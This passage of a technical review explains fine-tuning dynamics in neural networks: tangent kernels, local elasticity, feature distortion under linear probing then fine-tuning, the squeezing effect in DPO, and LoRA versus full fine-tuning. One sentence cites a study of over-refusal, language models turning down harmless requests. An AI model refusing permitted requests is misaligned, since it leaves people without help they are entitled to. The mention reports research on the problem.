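For an input orthogonal to the training input, the cosine between the two inputs' activations rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.68 after four. The third layer receives activations with a cosine of 0.49, so a step on its weights changes its output on the orthogonal input about half as much as on the training input.

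These figures are only a guide, because trained networks are not random and many subtract averages between layers. The overlap is much larger in some pretrained networks. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) reports average cosines of 0.996 to 0.998 between the features of texts in RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with 125 million weights. A gradient step on the head for one text would then change the scores of almost every text by a similar amount.

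### The tangent kernel

The layers' effects can be combined into a single function of two inputs. Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the network's output at x with respect to every weight, and let e be the slope of the loss with respect to that output. A step on x changes the weights by −ηe∇f(x). To first order, the output on x′ changes by

−ηe K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′)·∇f(x).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For the tiny network f(x) = v·b·x with v = 2 and b = 1, the slopes with respect to v and b are (1, 2) at x = 1 and (5, 10) at x = 5, so K is 25. With a learning rate of 0.05 and e = −2, the predicted rise in the output at x = 5 is 2.5. The actual rise is 2.6 because both weights change together, an effect that a first-order approximation omits.

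In a fully connected network, K is a sum with one term per layer, (h·h′)(g·g′). Here h and h′ are what enters the layer on each of the two inputs, and g and g′ are the gradients of the network's output with respect to that layer's output. The two inputs therefore interact through a layer only if both dot products are nonzero. A ReLU neuron at zero has a slope of zero, so only neurons active on both inputs contribute to g·g′.

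ReLU thus has two opposing effects, making activations more alike but letting fewer neurons transmit the update. The table shows the net result for a very wide random network with one hidden layer, no biases and inputs of equal length. The network is scaled so that both layers contribute equally when x′ = x. The last two columns give the change in output on x′ as a share of the change on x.

| Cosine between x and x′ | Linear network | ReLU network |
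|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
| −1 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The update now also changes the output on an orthogonal input, by 0.16. All of that change comes from the head, since the input's features do not change. The output on the opposite input stays the same, whereas in a linear network it would change by as much as the output on the training input, in the other direction.

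### Local elasticity

He and Su studied this difference experimentally in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019). They call a classifier locally elastic if a gradient step on x changes its prediction a lot for inputs similar to x and little for dissimilar ones. Their main measure is the size of the change in prediction at another input x′ divided by the size of the change at x.

Linear classifiers lack this property. In a linear network with a bias, a training step on x changes the output on x′ by (x·x′ + 1)/(x·x + 1) times as much as it changes the output on x. A step on (1, 0) therefore changes the output on (9, 0) five times as much as the output on (1, 0). For a wide two-layer ReLU network whose first layer trains, He and Su multiply this ratio by the share of neurons active on x that are also active on x′. With random weights, that share is two-thirds for (1, 0) and (0, 1),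 so the ratio falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

The extra factor does little to reduce the change at inputs that are far away in the same direction. The inputs (1, 0) and (9, 0) share about 79% of the active neurons, so the change at (9, 0) is still 3.9 times the change at (1, 0). He and Su's synthetic experiments do not test this case, because all their points lie on bounded curves or surfaces.

In those experiments, the network had to separate two interleaved curves around a ring, or two nested box-shaped surfaces. For pairs of points, He and Su compared the ratio with the distance between the points along the curve or surface. The correlation was −0.97 on the curves and −0.92 on the boxes for ReLU networks, but only −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same size.

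They also took single gradient steps on photographs of tabby cats with ResNet-152, a large pretrained image classifier. In one example, the predictions for a tiger cat changed about 15 times as much as those for a warplane, although the warplane was closer to the tabby in pixel distance. Across 50 such steps, the changes were significantly larger for tiger cats than for warplanes in a rank test. Yet the reported average ratio is higher for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). A few cases with tiny denominators can dominate an average of ratios, which may explain the conflict, but the conflict still makes this evidence weaker than the synthetic results.

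Training appears to make networks more elastic. He and Su trained a network to tell handwritten 5s and 8s from 3s and 9s, without telling it which of the first group were 5s. They then grouped the 5s and 8s by how strongly a step on one changed the prediction for another. This separated the two digits with 75.9% accuracy, compared with 50.9% when the network began from random weights and 51.0% for a linear network. However, the result depended heavily on the data. Accuracy fell to 53.7% when the contrasting digits were 6s and 9s, and the best result on pairs of CIFAR-10 categories was 63.0%.

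### A formula for feature change

Elasticity concerns outputs, but the same algebra gives the change in features. Tomihari and Sato derive it for a classifier with feature extractor φ and initial head V₀. After one gradient step on all the training examples, the features of any input x change by

η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

Here δᵢ is the prediction error on example i, the one-hot label minus the predicted probabilities. The head maps this error over classes to a direction in feature space. Θ is the tangent kernel of the features, a matrix whose entries are inner products between one feature's gradient at x and another's at xᵢ.

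The formula follows from the chain rule. The output depends on the extractor's weights only through the features, so example i changes those weights by η(∂φ(xᵢ))ᵀV₀ᵀδᵢ, where ∂φ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to those weights. Multiplying by ∂φ(x) gives the resulting change in the features at x.

In a linear extractor, the gradient of each feature is x, placed in that feature's own row of weights, so Θ(x, xᵢ) is x·xᵢ times the identity matrix. If x is orthogonal to every training input, every term is zero and the features of x do not change. The distortion theorem relies on this invariance. In a deep network, the features of x stay unchanged to first order only if every Θ(x, xᵢ) is zero or the terms cancel.

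### Why a probed head moves features less

According to the distortion theory, LP-FT preserves features because the head starts close to its ideal value. In Tomihari and Sato's formula, this effect appears as smaller errors δᵢ after probing. The formula also includes the head V₀, and they argue that its size matters too.

Doubling the head's weights doubles the gradient that reaches the features, so the features change twice as much in each step. The larger head also doubles the effect of any feature change on the output, so the output change that comes through the features quadruples. A given change in output therefore needs half as much change in the features.

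Probing enlarges the head because of the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Once most examples are on the right side of the boundary, a larger head reduces the loss further by making the correct predictions more confident. Full fine-tuning can also increase confidence by moving the features apart, but probing trains only the head. The nearly parallel features of RoBERTa-base probably contribute too, since a head must be large to produce very different scores from almost identical feature vectors.

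Tomihari and Sato tested this on RoBERTa-base with 13 text classification datasets. On CB, a small dataset for judging whether one statement follows from another, the norm of the head (the square root of its summed squared weights) rose from 0.95 to 24.8 during probing, but only to 0.96 during ordinary fine-tuning. On Amazon reviews, probing raised it from 0.95 to 120. On a dataset of ambiguous pronouns, however, probing shrank the norm almost to zero.

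After fine-tuning on the Amazon reviews, they measured how far the features had moved, both on new Amazon reviews and on three other sentiment datasets:

| Test data | Fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | 19.4 | 2.27 |
| DynaSent (OOD) | 18.0 | 2.54 |
| SemEval, from Twitter (OOD) | 16.8 | 2.06 |
| SST-5, film reviews (OOD) | 18.4 | 1.86 |

Fine-tuning moved OOD features 87% to 95% as far as ID features. This is roughly what the layerwise rule predicts if texts from all four sources produce similar activations. LP-FT reduced the movement on SST-5 by 90% but changed average OOD accuracy by at most 1.3 points on any of the three datasets. Most of the movement under ordinary fine-tuning therefore did little harm there.

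LP-FT used a tenth of the learning rate on the Amazon data, which could also explain the tenfold reduction. RTE, another dataset of sentence pairs, is a fairer comparison because the learning rates were equal. On RTE, LP-FT's features moved 3.3 units and those of ordinary fine-tuning moved 21.2, even though LP-FT used smaller batches.

One experiment tested the effect of the head's size more directly by rescaling the head by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to less feature movement, whether the head was random or probed. At large norms, features still tended to move less with a probed head than with a random one, so size is part of the explanation, but alignment seems to matter too. The pattern was less clear on CB, which has only 225 training examples.

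Training the probe for longer also leaves smaller errors to drive changes in the features. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), analyses the number of probing epochs as a way to control how much the features adapt. This suggests choosing the length of probing according to how well the pretrained features suit the task.

### The cost in calibration

A large head can make a classifier overconfident. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 18.9 percentage points after LP-FT and 13.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gap in any confidence band was 40.8 points after LP-FT and 23.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. On CB, however, the average gap was slightly smaller after LP-FT.

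Temperature scaling removes most of the overconfidence. It divides all the classifier's scores by one number fitted on held-out data, which is equivalent to shrinking the head and its bias after training. This keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change. On BoolQ, the average gap after LP-FT fell to 2.4 points. A large head can thus limit feature movement during training without leaving the final classifier overconfident.

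Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that their theory is limited because it is a first-order approximation and treats fine-tuning as a single pass of gradient descent, with all errors and gradients taken from the starting point. Their experiments instead ran for ten epochs with Adam. On RTE, classifiers they built directly from the initial tangent kernel, with a random head, reached 53.0% accuracy, while fine-tuning reached 74.7%. But the kernel classifier used 250 training examples and fine-tuning used over 2,200, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the approximation.

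### Updates that change other answers

In a classifier or language model, a step on one answer also changes the probabilities of other answers, because probabilities must add up to 1. Ren, whose thesis includes earlier work with Danica Sutherland on fine-tuning language models, separates the effect of a step into three factors. For a step on x, the change in the log-probabilities of the answers to x′ is approximately

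−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x).

G is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target, and K is the tangent kernel for all the answers' scores. A accounts for normalisation by subtracting from each score change the average change over all answers, weighted by their probabilities. An answer becomes more probable only if its score rises by more than this average.

As a result, training on one question can reduce the probability of the correct answer to another, even if the training example doesn't contain that answer. For example, if the step raises the score of "Paris" on a question about Italy, "Rome" becomes less probable unless its score also rises enough to compensate.

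*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, where language models turn down harmless requests. It considers only the first word or word piece of the response, to which the formula applies directly, because later words depend on earlier ones. Ren extends the analysis to full sequences and uses it to explain why a particular kind of hallucination emerges during fine-tuning.

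Over many steps, the same factors can make a prediction change direction. Ren found that predictions for hard examples follow a zigzag path during training, and traced this to changes in G. A plausible explanation is that similar examples with other labels dominate at first, but their errors shrink as the network fits them, and the hard example's own label then has the most influence on its prediction.

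Training can also push an answer down. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of responses, raising the preferred one and lowering the rejected one. When gradient descent lowers an answer's log-probability, every other answer's score rises in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of them gains most and the unlikely ones gain almost nothing.

Suppose four answers have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a step with learning rate 1 acts directly on their scores:

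| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down the likely answer A raises all the others. But pushing down the unlikely answer D also lowers B and C, and nearly all the probability goes to A. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. If B is the preferred response, a DPO update that pushes D down hard can make B less probable, even though the update also includes a gradient that raises B.

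*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that the problem arises in models that handle both images and text when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns a low probability. DPO reduces the gradient for such pairs, but often not by enough. The paper therefore attributes the squeezing to an unregulated gradient from the rejected response, not to an inherent flaw in learning from preferences.

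### When the first-order picture holds

The kernel formulas are accurate for a sufficiently small step, but using the initial kernel to predict a whole fine-tuning run requires much stronger conditions. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) state two: changes in the output must be close to the first-order prediction, and the gradients ∇f must stay close to their initial values. They call the second condition "fixed features", but the features here are the gradients, and the activations can still change.

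The classic guarantee covers infinitely wide networks with random initial weights. Malladi and colleagues extend it to pretrained networks by assuming that the new task is nearly a special case of pretraining, so that an infinitely wide model would already solve it. If the model was trained to fill in missing words, a prompt can put the new task in that form. To classify the sentiment of a review, for example, one appends "It was" and a blank, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". With such a prompt, the weights need to change only slightly.

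A new, randomly initialized head violates that assumption because its initial errors do not shrink to zero as the network gets wider. The theorem therefore does not cover the case in which Kumar and colleagues predict the most distortion.

Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 tasks, a classifier built from the initial kernel consistently came close to prompted fine-tuning, and the two conditions also held during training on eight of these. With 16 examples per class, the kernel reached 88.3% on one sentiment task, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, the kernel reached 56.0% and fine-tuning reached 80.3%. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which may have given the model too little information about the task.

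Prompts mattered on other tasks as well. Without one, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only three. A large learning rate can also take training outside the kernel regime. This happened on a news classification task with the learning rate that worked best for Adam, even though the kernel did well on that task.

The count of eight tasks depends on lenient thresholds that Malladi and colleagues set by hand. The first-order model, for instance, had to recover only half the improvement from fine-tuning. An approximation that misses up to half the improvement is too rough to predict the features of individual inputs.

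Adam also needs a different kernel. Early in training, its steps depend mainly on the signs of the gradient, so the kernel is ∇f(x′)·sign(∇f(x)), which is not symmetric. In the earlier linear example, a sign step computed to raise the output on (1, 0.1) also raises it on (−0.1, 1), but a sign step computed to raise the output on (−0.1, 1) lowers it on (1, 0.1). Malladi and colleagues cite a result that no kernel describes Adam in general, particularly late in training with large batches.

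Malladi and colleagues and Tomihari and Sato both show that LoRA's kernel approximates the kernel of full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato assume a linear feature extractor, and in their result the part of the kernel that acts through the features differs between the two methods by a constant factor. LoRA should therefore spread updates between inputs in much the same pattern as full fine-tuning, if training stays in the kernel regime and the added matrices are not too small.

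A later test tried to keep training in that regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, penalised the squared distance from the starting weights while they trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA. They then compared the outputs with those of the first-order model:

| Task and penalty strength | Distance from starting weights | Gap to first-order model | Accuracy |
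|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability, 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| Grammatical acceptability, 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| Grammatical acceptability, 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| Sentiment, 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| Sentiment, 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| Sentiment, 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| Sentiment, 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that regularised fine-tuning is close to linear. In their results, regularisation mostly reduces the gap from linear behaviour, but the remaining gap is too large to support that conclusion. On the sentiment task, the strongest penalty cut the distance from the starting weights by 88% but the gap by only 39%, and a weak penalty made the gap larger. Their upper bound on the gap also grows with training time and does not go to zero as the penalty strengthens.

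There is some evidence that the kernel changes slowly. In Ren's experiments on handwritten digits, the strength of one digit's influence on another stayed relatively stable during training. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) bases a fine-tuning method on the first-order approximation and cites empirical support for it in pretrained language models.

These tests don't show whether the first-order model is accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Malladi and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on test examples from the same task, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also worked within each task. The approximation could be good within a task and poor on a different population of inputs, because the training loss does not limit how much the gradients change on inputs unlike the training data.

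## What happens when training builds new features

In the kernel regime, or lazy training, the tangent kernel stays nearly constant throughout training. In the feature-learning regime, or rich training, the features change enough to change the kernel too. A late step on one input can then change outputs that an early step on the same input would not have changed. Most fine-tuning runs probably fall between these extremes.

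### What decides the regime

How much training changes the features depends partly on the initial scale of the weights. In the network f(x) = v·b·x, the kernel at x = 1 is v² + b². Suppose training has to raise the output there by 1. If v and b both start at 10, they grow to about 10.05 and the kernel goes from 200 to 202. If both start at 0.1, they grow to about 1 and the kernel goes from 0.02 to 2.02.

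Width matters because many units can each contribute a small part of a change in the output. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of N such units, with weights of 1 or −1, and divides by √N. To raise the network's output by 1, each weight has to move by only about 0.5/√N, which is 0.005 for 10,000 units. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel does not change. This result depends on dividing by √N. If the network divides by N instead, each weight has to move by about 0.5 regardless of the number of units, so even an infinitely wide network can learn features.

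A large learning rate can also take training out of the kernel regime. With v = 2, b = 1 and a target of 3 at x = 1, a step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the output by 7 instead of the predicted 5.

The effect of the head's starting value depends on the size of the features. If v starts at 0 and b at 10, the network reaches an output of 1 by raising v to 0.1, and b hardly changes. If v starts at 0 and b at 0.1, both weights must grow to about 1, so the feature becomes ten times as large.

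### Why a fixed kernel is not enough

In the kernel regime, training changes the output at any input x′ by a weighted sum of the kernel values K(x′, xᵢ) over the training inputs xᵢ. The labels affect the weights but not K, which depends only on the network's starting point. In the feature-learning regime, the labels also change which inputs the network treats as similar.

A linear network with two input coordinates and two features shows the difference. The training inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target is 4x₁. The features start as 0.01x₁ and 0.01x₂, and the head weights start at zero. Under gradient flow, the first feature grows to about 2x₁ and its head weight to about 2. The second feature stays at 0.01x₂ because the error is never correlated with x₂.

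Before training, a gradient step on (1, 1) does not change the output on (1, −1). After training, the features of the two inputs are almost identical, (2, 0.01) and (2, −0.01), and a step on (1, 1) changes the output on (1, −1) a third as much as it changes the output on (1, 1). The initial kernel stays zero for this pair, so it cannot describe the trained network.

The same change affects unfamiliar inputs. In the input (0.2, 5), the second coordinate is 25 times the first, but the trained features are (0.4, 0.05), so the second feature is only an eighth of the first. The training inputs span the whole plane, including the x₂ direction, but fitting the labels did not require a stronger response to x₂. The old x₂ feature is intact, but the response to x₁ is now 200 times as strong per unit of input as the response to x₂.

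### Weights grow where the output is sensitive

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general form of this pattern, called the deep neural feature ansatz. For each training example, the gradient of the network's output with respect to a layer's input shows how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of that input. The average gradient outer product is the outer product of this gradient with itself, averaged over the training examples. According to the ansatz, if W is the layer's weight matrix, WᵀW is proportional to this average throughout training.

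WᵀW determines how strongly a layer responds to each input direction. In the example above, its diagonal entries are about 4 and 0.0001. The output is 4x₁, so its gradient with respect to the input is (4, 0) everywhere, and the outer product of that gradient with itself has diagonal entries 16 and 0. WᵀW is almost exactly proportional to this outer product, as balancedness requires in a two-layer linear network that starts near zero.

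For deep non-linear networks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz only in restricted cases, such as training one layer at a time from zero. They also tested it on networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 classification tasks, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. Agreement was better in networks of finite width and in those that started near zero, where we would expect more feature learning.

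Part of this correlation is built in, because the chain rule puts W into the gradient on both sides of the outer product. A high correlation therefore does not show that sensitivity makes the weights grow. There are also rival explanations. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites one, a "Features at Convergence Theorem", which the cited work's title presents as a first-principles alternative.

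A layer that strengthens whatever predicts the training labels will also strengthen accidental cues. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to 1,000 photographs of trucks and planes, gold for trucks and black for planes. In a network trained on these images, the first layer's strongest weights were all on the star. Such a network will probably classify a truck with a black star as a plane, even if the rest of the image is ordinary.

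A network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces relied more on the eyes than on the lips. It was right on 90.8% of test images. Pasting one person's lips onto every face lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, but pasting one person's eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. Each edit makes the faces unlike the training data in just one respect, and how far accuracy falls depends on whether the learned weights are strong for the feature that changed.

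Training accuracy can reach its maximum before this reweighting happens. In another experiment with stars, a network classified nearly all its training images correctly while test accuracy stayed at about 80%. With further training, the weights on the star grew and test accuracy rose to 99.4%. This gain on familiar data depended on the star, so the same change would make the network more likely to misclassify images if the star's colour no longer matched the label.

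Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the parts of its input, shows a similar dependence. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer model that receives example inputs with their values, then must give the value of a query input. It succeeds by attending to examples with the same input as the query. All training inputs come from a fixed set of perpendicular vectors, and the test inputs come from a different set.

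For a new vector u of length 1, the attention score for a match is proportional to the squared length of u's projection onto the training span minus u's squared overlap with the normalised average of the training vectors. If the new vectors are all perpendicular to the span, every score is zero, so the model attends equally to all examples and does no better than guessing. The score is also zero if u is the normalised average, even though that average lies inside the span. This is because training strengthened the differences between the training vectors, and their average contains none of them.

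### Which pretrained features training reuses

These networks mostly learned from scratch. After pretraining, some features are already strong, and their strength affects which of them the network will use for a new task. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) derives this effect exactly for diagonal linear networks, where each input coordinate acts as one feature.

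They assume that pretraining starts from vanishingly small weights, that the new head starts at a constant size γ, and that gradient flow fits both tasks perfectly. Among all solutions that fit the new task, fine-tuning then finds the one with the lowest total cost. Giving a feature the weight β costs

c × q(2β/c), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Here c is the size of the feature's pretrained weight plus γ². The formula gives these costs:

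| Starting strength c | Weight 1 on one feature | Weight 0.5 on each of two features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 8.62 | 7.25 |
| 0.0001 | 17.81 | 16.42 |

The penalty for using a feature that pretraining left at 0.0001 is 19 times the penalty for using one at 1, so fine-tuning tends to use pretrained features when they can fit the data. The formula also determines how many features fine-tuning uses. At c = 10, splitting a weight between two equally useful features halves the penalty, so training spreads the weight widely. At c = 0.0001, splitting reduces the penalty by only 8%, so a feature that fits slightly better than the others tends to get most of the weight.

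A single fine-tuning run can therefore be lazy for some features and rich for others. Lippl and Lindsey describe an intermediate case, nested feature selection, in which the pretrained features are weak enough to compete but still much stronger than the rest. The fine-tuned network then relies on a small subset of the pretrained features. A large new head weakens the preference for pretrained features because a larger γ raises c for every feature.

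In image classifiers, rescaling the pretrained weights before fine-tuning made ResNets more accurate, and they then relied on a lower-dimensional part of their pretrained representation. Vision transformers already relied on a lower-dimensional part without rescaling, and rescaling did not improve their accuracy. Accuracy here was measured on the new task. On unfamiliar inputs, using fewer of the pretrained features should help if the discarded ones are irrelevant there, and hurt if they are the ones that still work.

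### How much the features adapt

*How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how the length of head training controls feature change. It treats the prediction error left at the start of fine-tuning as the "energy" available for changing features. This energy is the average distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as 100% for the correct class. With two classes, it is 0.71 if the head predicts 50% for each and 0.14 if it gives the correct class 90%.

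They show that the average change in features is at most a constant times this energy, though they call the bound loose. In a two-layer linear model, longer head training steadily reduces the distance the features move, but the length of the final feature vectors first rises and then falls. With a moderate amount of head training, the features mainly stretch along their existing directions, which can separate overlapping classes. Without head training, the head changes direction in the early steps and pushes the features in inconsistent directions.

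An experiment by Ren and colleagues supports this description. They trained a small network's head for seven different lengths of time, fine-tuned the whole network after each, and then paired every resulting feature extractor with every resulting head. Heads from other runs worked poorly with the extractors that had adapted most. The extractors from runs with longer head training were largely interchangeable, so their features had kept a common arrangement.

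The best length of head training depends on the pretrained features. The last three columns give test accuracy on the new task, and the best length is the one with the highest validation accuracy:

| Pretraining data and new task | Head's training accuracy | No head training | 200 epochs | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels, then flowers | 59.7% | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
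| ImageNet with labels, then STL | 96.3% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, then STL | 75.2% | 86.8% | 84.8% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10, then flowers | 7.0% | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% |

Stopping the head's training early gave the best result in each case, though sometimes by very little. The energy explanation doesn't fit the last row. The head got only 7% of its training images right, so plenty of error remained to change the features, yet 200 epochs of head training still lowered the result by 17 points. Something else about the trained head must have done harm, possibly its size or direction.

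The direction of the remaining error matters as well as its size. Ren and colleagues trained the head on softened labels, with 90% of the weight on the correct class, then fine-tuned on ordinary labels. On STL, the features moved further than usual and validation accuracy rose from 97.6% to 97.9%. When they softened the labels only during fine-tuning, the features moved further still, but accuracy fell to 97.0% because fine-tuning had to undo some of the head's confidence.

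In practice, the error never reaches zero, because predicted probabilities never reach exactly 100% and many heads cannot fit all the training data. Ren and colleagues therefore doubt that LP-FT can leave features unchanged, though it does in Kumar and colleagues' theory.

### Adding one missing feature

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a case where probing cannot remove all the error. The inputs have d random Gaussian coordinates, and the correct output is the sum of m + 1 ReLU neurons, each with its own direction. Pretraining has found m of these directions exactly. The network has one spare neuron, with a random direction and a very small length α, and must learn the missing feature without damaging the m it already has.

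In two-timescale training, the head learns much faster than the hidden layer. In the idealised limit, the head always fits the current features as well as it can, which protects the old features.

1. Because the head is already at its best fit, no small change in any neuron's head weight can reduce the error.
2. Doubling the length of a ReLU neuron's weight vector has the same effect on the output as doubling its head weight. Changing the length therefore cannot reduce the error either, so every neuron keeps its length and can only turn.
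3. The spare neuron's output is tiny, so the head gives it a weight proportional to 1/α. This makes the gradient on the neuron larger by the same factor.
4. A movement of a given size also turns a vector of length α through an angle proportional to 1/α. Together, the two effects make the spare neuron turn 1/α² times as fast, or 10,000 times for α = 0.01.

As α goes to zero, the spare neuron can reach its direction before the old neurons turn at all. This protection depends on both the fast head and the new feature starting much smaller than the old ones.

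Boursier and Flammarion prove that the spare neuron converges to the missing direction with high probability. After a delay proportional to m, the gap closes exponentially. This takes a number of training examples proportional to d, regardless of m, whereas learning everything from scratch takes at least on the order of m × d.

The theorem assumes that the m + 1 directions are perpendicular and that d is at least a constant times m², so a random starting direction probably has little overlap with the old features. With too much overlap, the neuron can settle in a wrong direction that gradient descent does not escape. The theorem also assumes that the head learns infinitely faster and that the spare neuron is vanishingly small, and it covers only one new feature.

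The outcome of LP-FT here differs from what the linear theory predicts. Kumar and colleagues' Proposition 3.7 assumes that the pretrained features suffice for the new task, so no error remains after probing and fine-tuning leaves the extractor unchanged. In Boursier and Flammarion's setting, the old features are all correct but one needed feature is missing. ReLU outputs are correlated because they are never negative, so the probe can use the old features to partly make up for the missing one. With 20 old features and a spare neuron that starts perpendicular to all the correct directions, the probe makes each old feature's weight about 4% too large. These weights must shrink once the missing feature forms. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the hidden layer at the same time as the head, so the old features change direction while the head's weights readjust.

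Their simulation used 20 old features, 500 input coordinates and 4,000 training examples, with feature directions that were only roughly perpendicular. They measured damage to the old features by refitting the head to the old task and computing the remaining error. LP-FT had its lowest test error at epoch 160, before it had properly learned the new feature. By epoch 5,000 it had partly learned the new feature, but the old features had deteriorated about as much as under plain fine-tuning, and test error had risen.

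Turning an old feature roughly 4 degrees away from its correct direction (a cosine of about 0.997) was enough to hurt predictions. With a learning rate 1,000 times larger for the head, the network learned the new feature with almost no damage, though training took more epochs. A penalty on the hidden layer's distance from its pretrained weights also worked well, but it worked much worse when extended to all the weights.

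Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) caused less damage than plain fine-tuning when the experiments started from an actual pretrained network instead of the idealised one. Probing first can therefore still help when features are missing, but it isn't guaranteed to. In these experiments, the inputs follow the same Gaussian distribution in pretraining and fine-tuning, and only the labels differ. The experiments therefore test whether old features survive, which is necessary for good performance on the old task, but they don't test how the network performs on new kinds of input.

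### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA would also solve Boursier and Flammarion's task, since it keeps the old weights frozen. Whether it otherwise behaves like full fine-tuning depends on how far training departs from the kernel regime.

LoRA adds the product PQ to a frozen weight matrix. Q has r rows and starts with random entries of variance σ², and P starts at zero. The first step on an input x therefore changes only P. On another input x′, the layer's output changes by

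−η (Qx·Qx′) δ, compared with −η (x·x′) δ for full fine-tuning.

On average over random choices of Q, Qx·Qx′ equals σ²r times x·x′. So LoRA's first step equals a full fine-tuning step with a different learning rate, plus a random deviation. This is the intuition behind Tomihari and Sato's proof that the two methods have similar kernels.

If an unfamiliar input x′ is perpendicular to x and has the same length, full fine-tuning of a linear layer doesn't change the features of x′. Because of the deviation, LoRA typically changes them by about 1/√r of the change at x, which is 35% for r = 8 and 6% for r = 256. Later updates to Q don't remove this effect, because they lie in the span of the training inputs and leave Qx′ at its random initial value. In a linear extractor, LoRA therefore breaks the invariance that the distortion theorem relies on.

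Tomihari and Sato's guarantee is also uninformative at ranks people often use, such as 8 and 16. It holds with probability at least 1 − 4exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4), where r is the rank and ε sets the allowed error. This bound is negative for every ε between 0 and 1 when r is below 38. The guarantee also covers only pairs of training inputs.

Their measurements on RoBERTa-base partly support the match. On CB, the kernel's feature part had a similar rank under LoRA (500) and full fine-tuning (608), and a similar distribution of strengths. But it contributed only 0.04% of the predicted change in output under LoRA, compared with 20% under full fine-tuning. The initial kernel doesn't seem to describe the whole LoRA run, probably because the kernel's feature part grows as P moves away from zero. If it did, LoRA would be little more than linear probing, but on RTE, a similar dataset, LoRA moved the features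 by 10.6 units, half as far as full fine-tuning.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, use the singular value decomposition to examine the weights at the end of training. The decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing terms, while LoRA added strong new terms, which they call intruder dimensions, whose directions had little similarity to any in the pretrained matrix.

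In LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, intruder dimensions grew gradually during training and appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, a network trained on mathematics had none and closely resembled the fully fine-tuned one. With a different setting for the scale of the LoRA update, however, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank, though accuracy on the new task was equally good.

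Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, cutting it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the increase in loss on pretraining text and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained terms of similar strength increased forgetting instead. This is good evidence that intruders interfere with the model's predictions on text unlike the fine-tuning data, and that much of their strength is unnecessary for the new task.

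LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning after a single task in most of their comparisons, even when both learned the task equally well. It forgot more at high learning rates. It also forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning when they trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. They retrained the head for every test, so the forgetting came from changes in the features.

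The kernel account is therefore most reliable for high ranks, small updates and inputs similar to the training data. At low rank, the random deviation is already large at the first step. Long training, high learning rates and repeated merging also let intruder dimensions build up. Two networks can then score equally well on the fine-tuning task but differ on other text.

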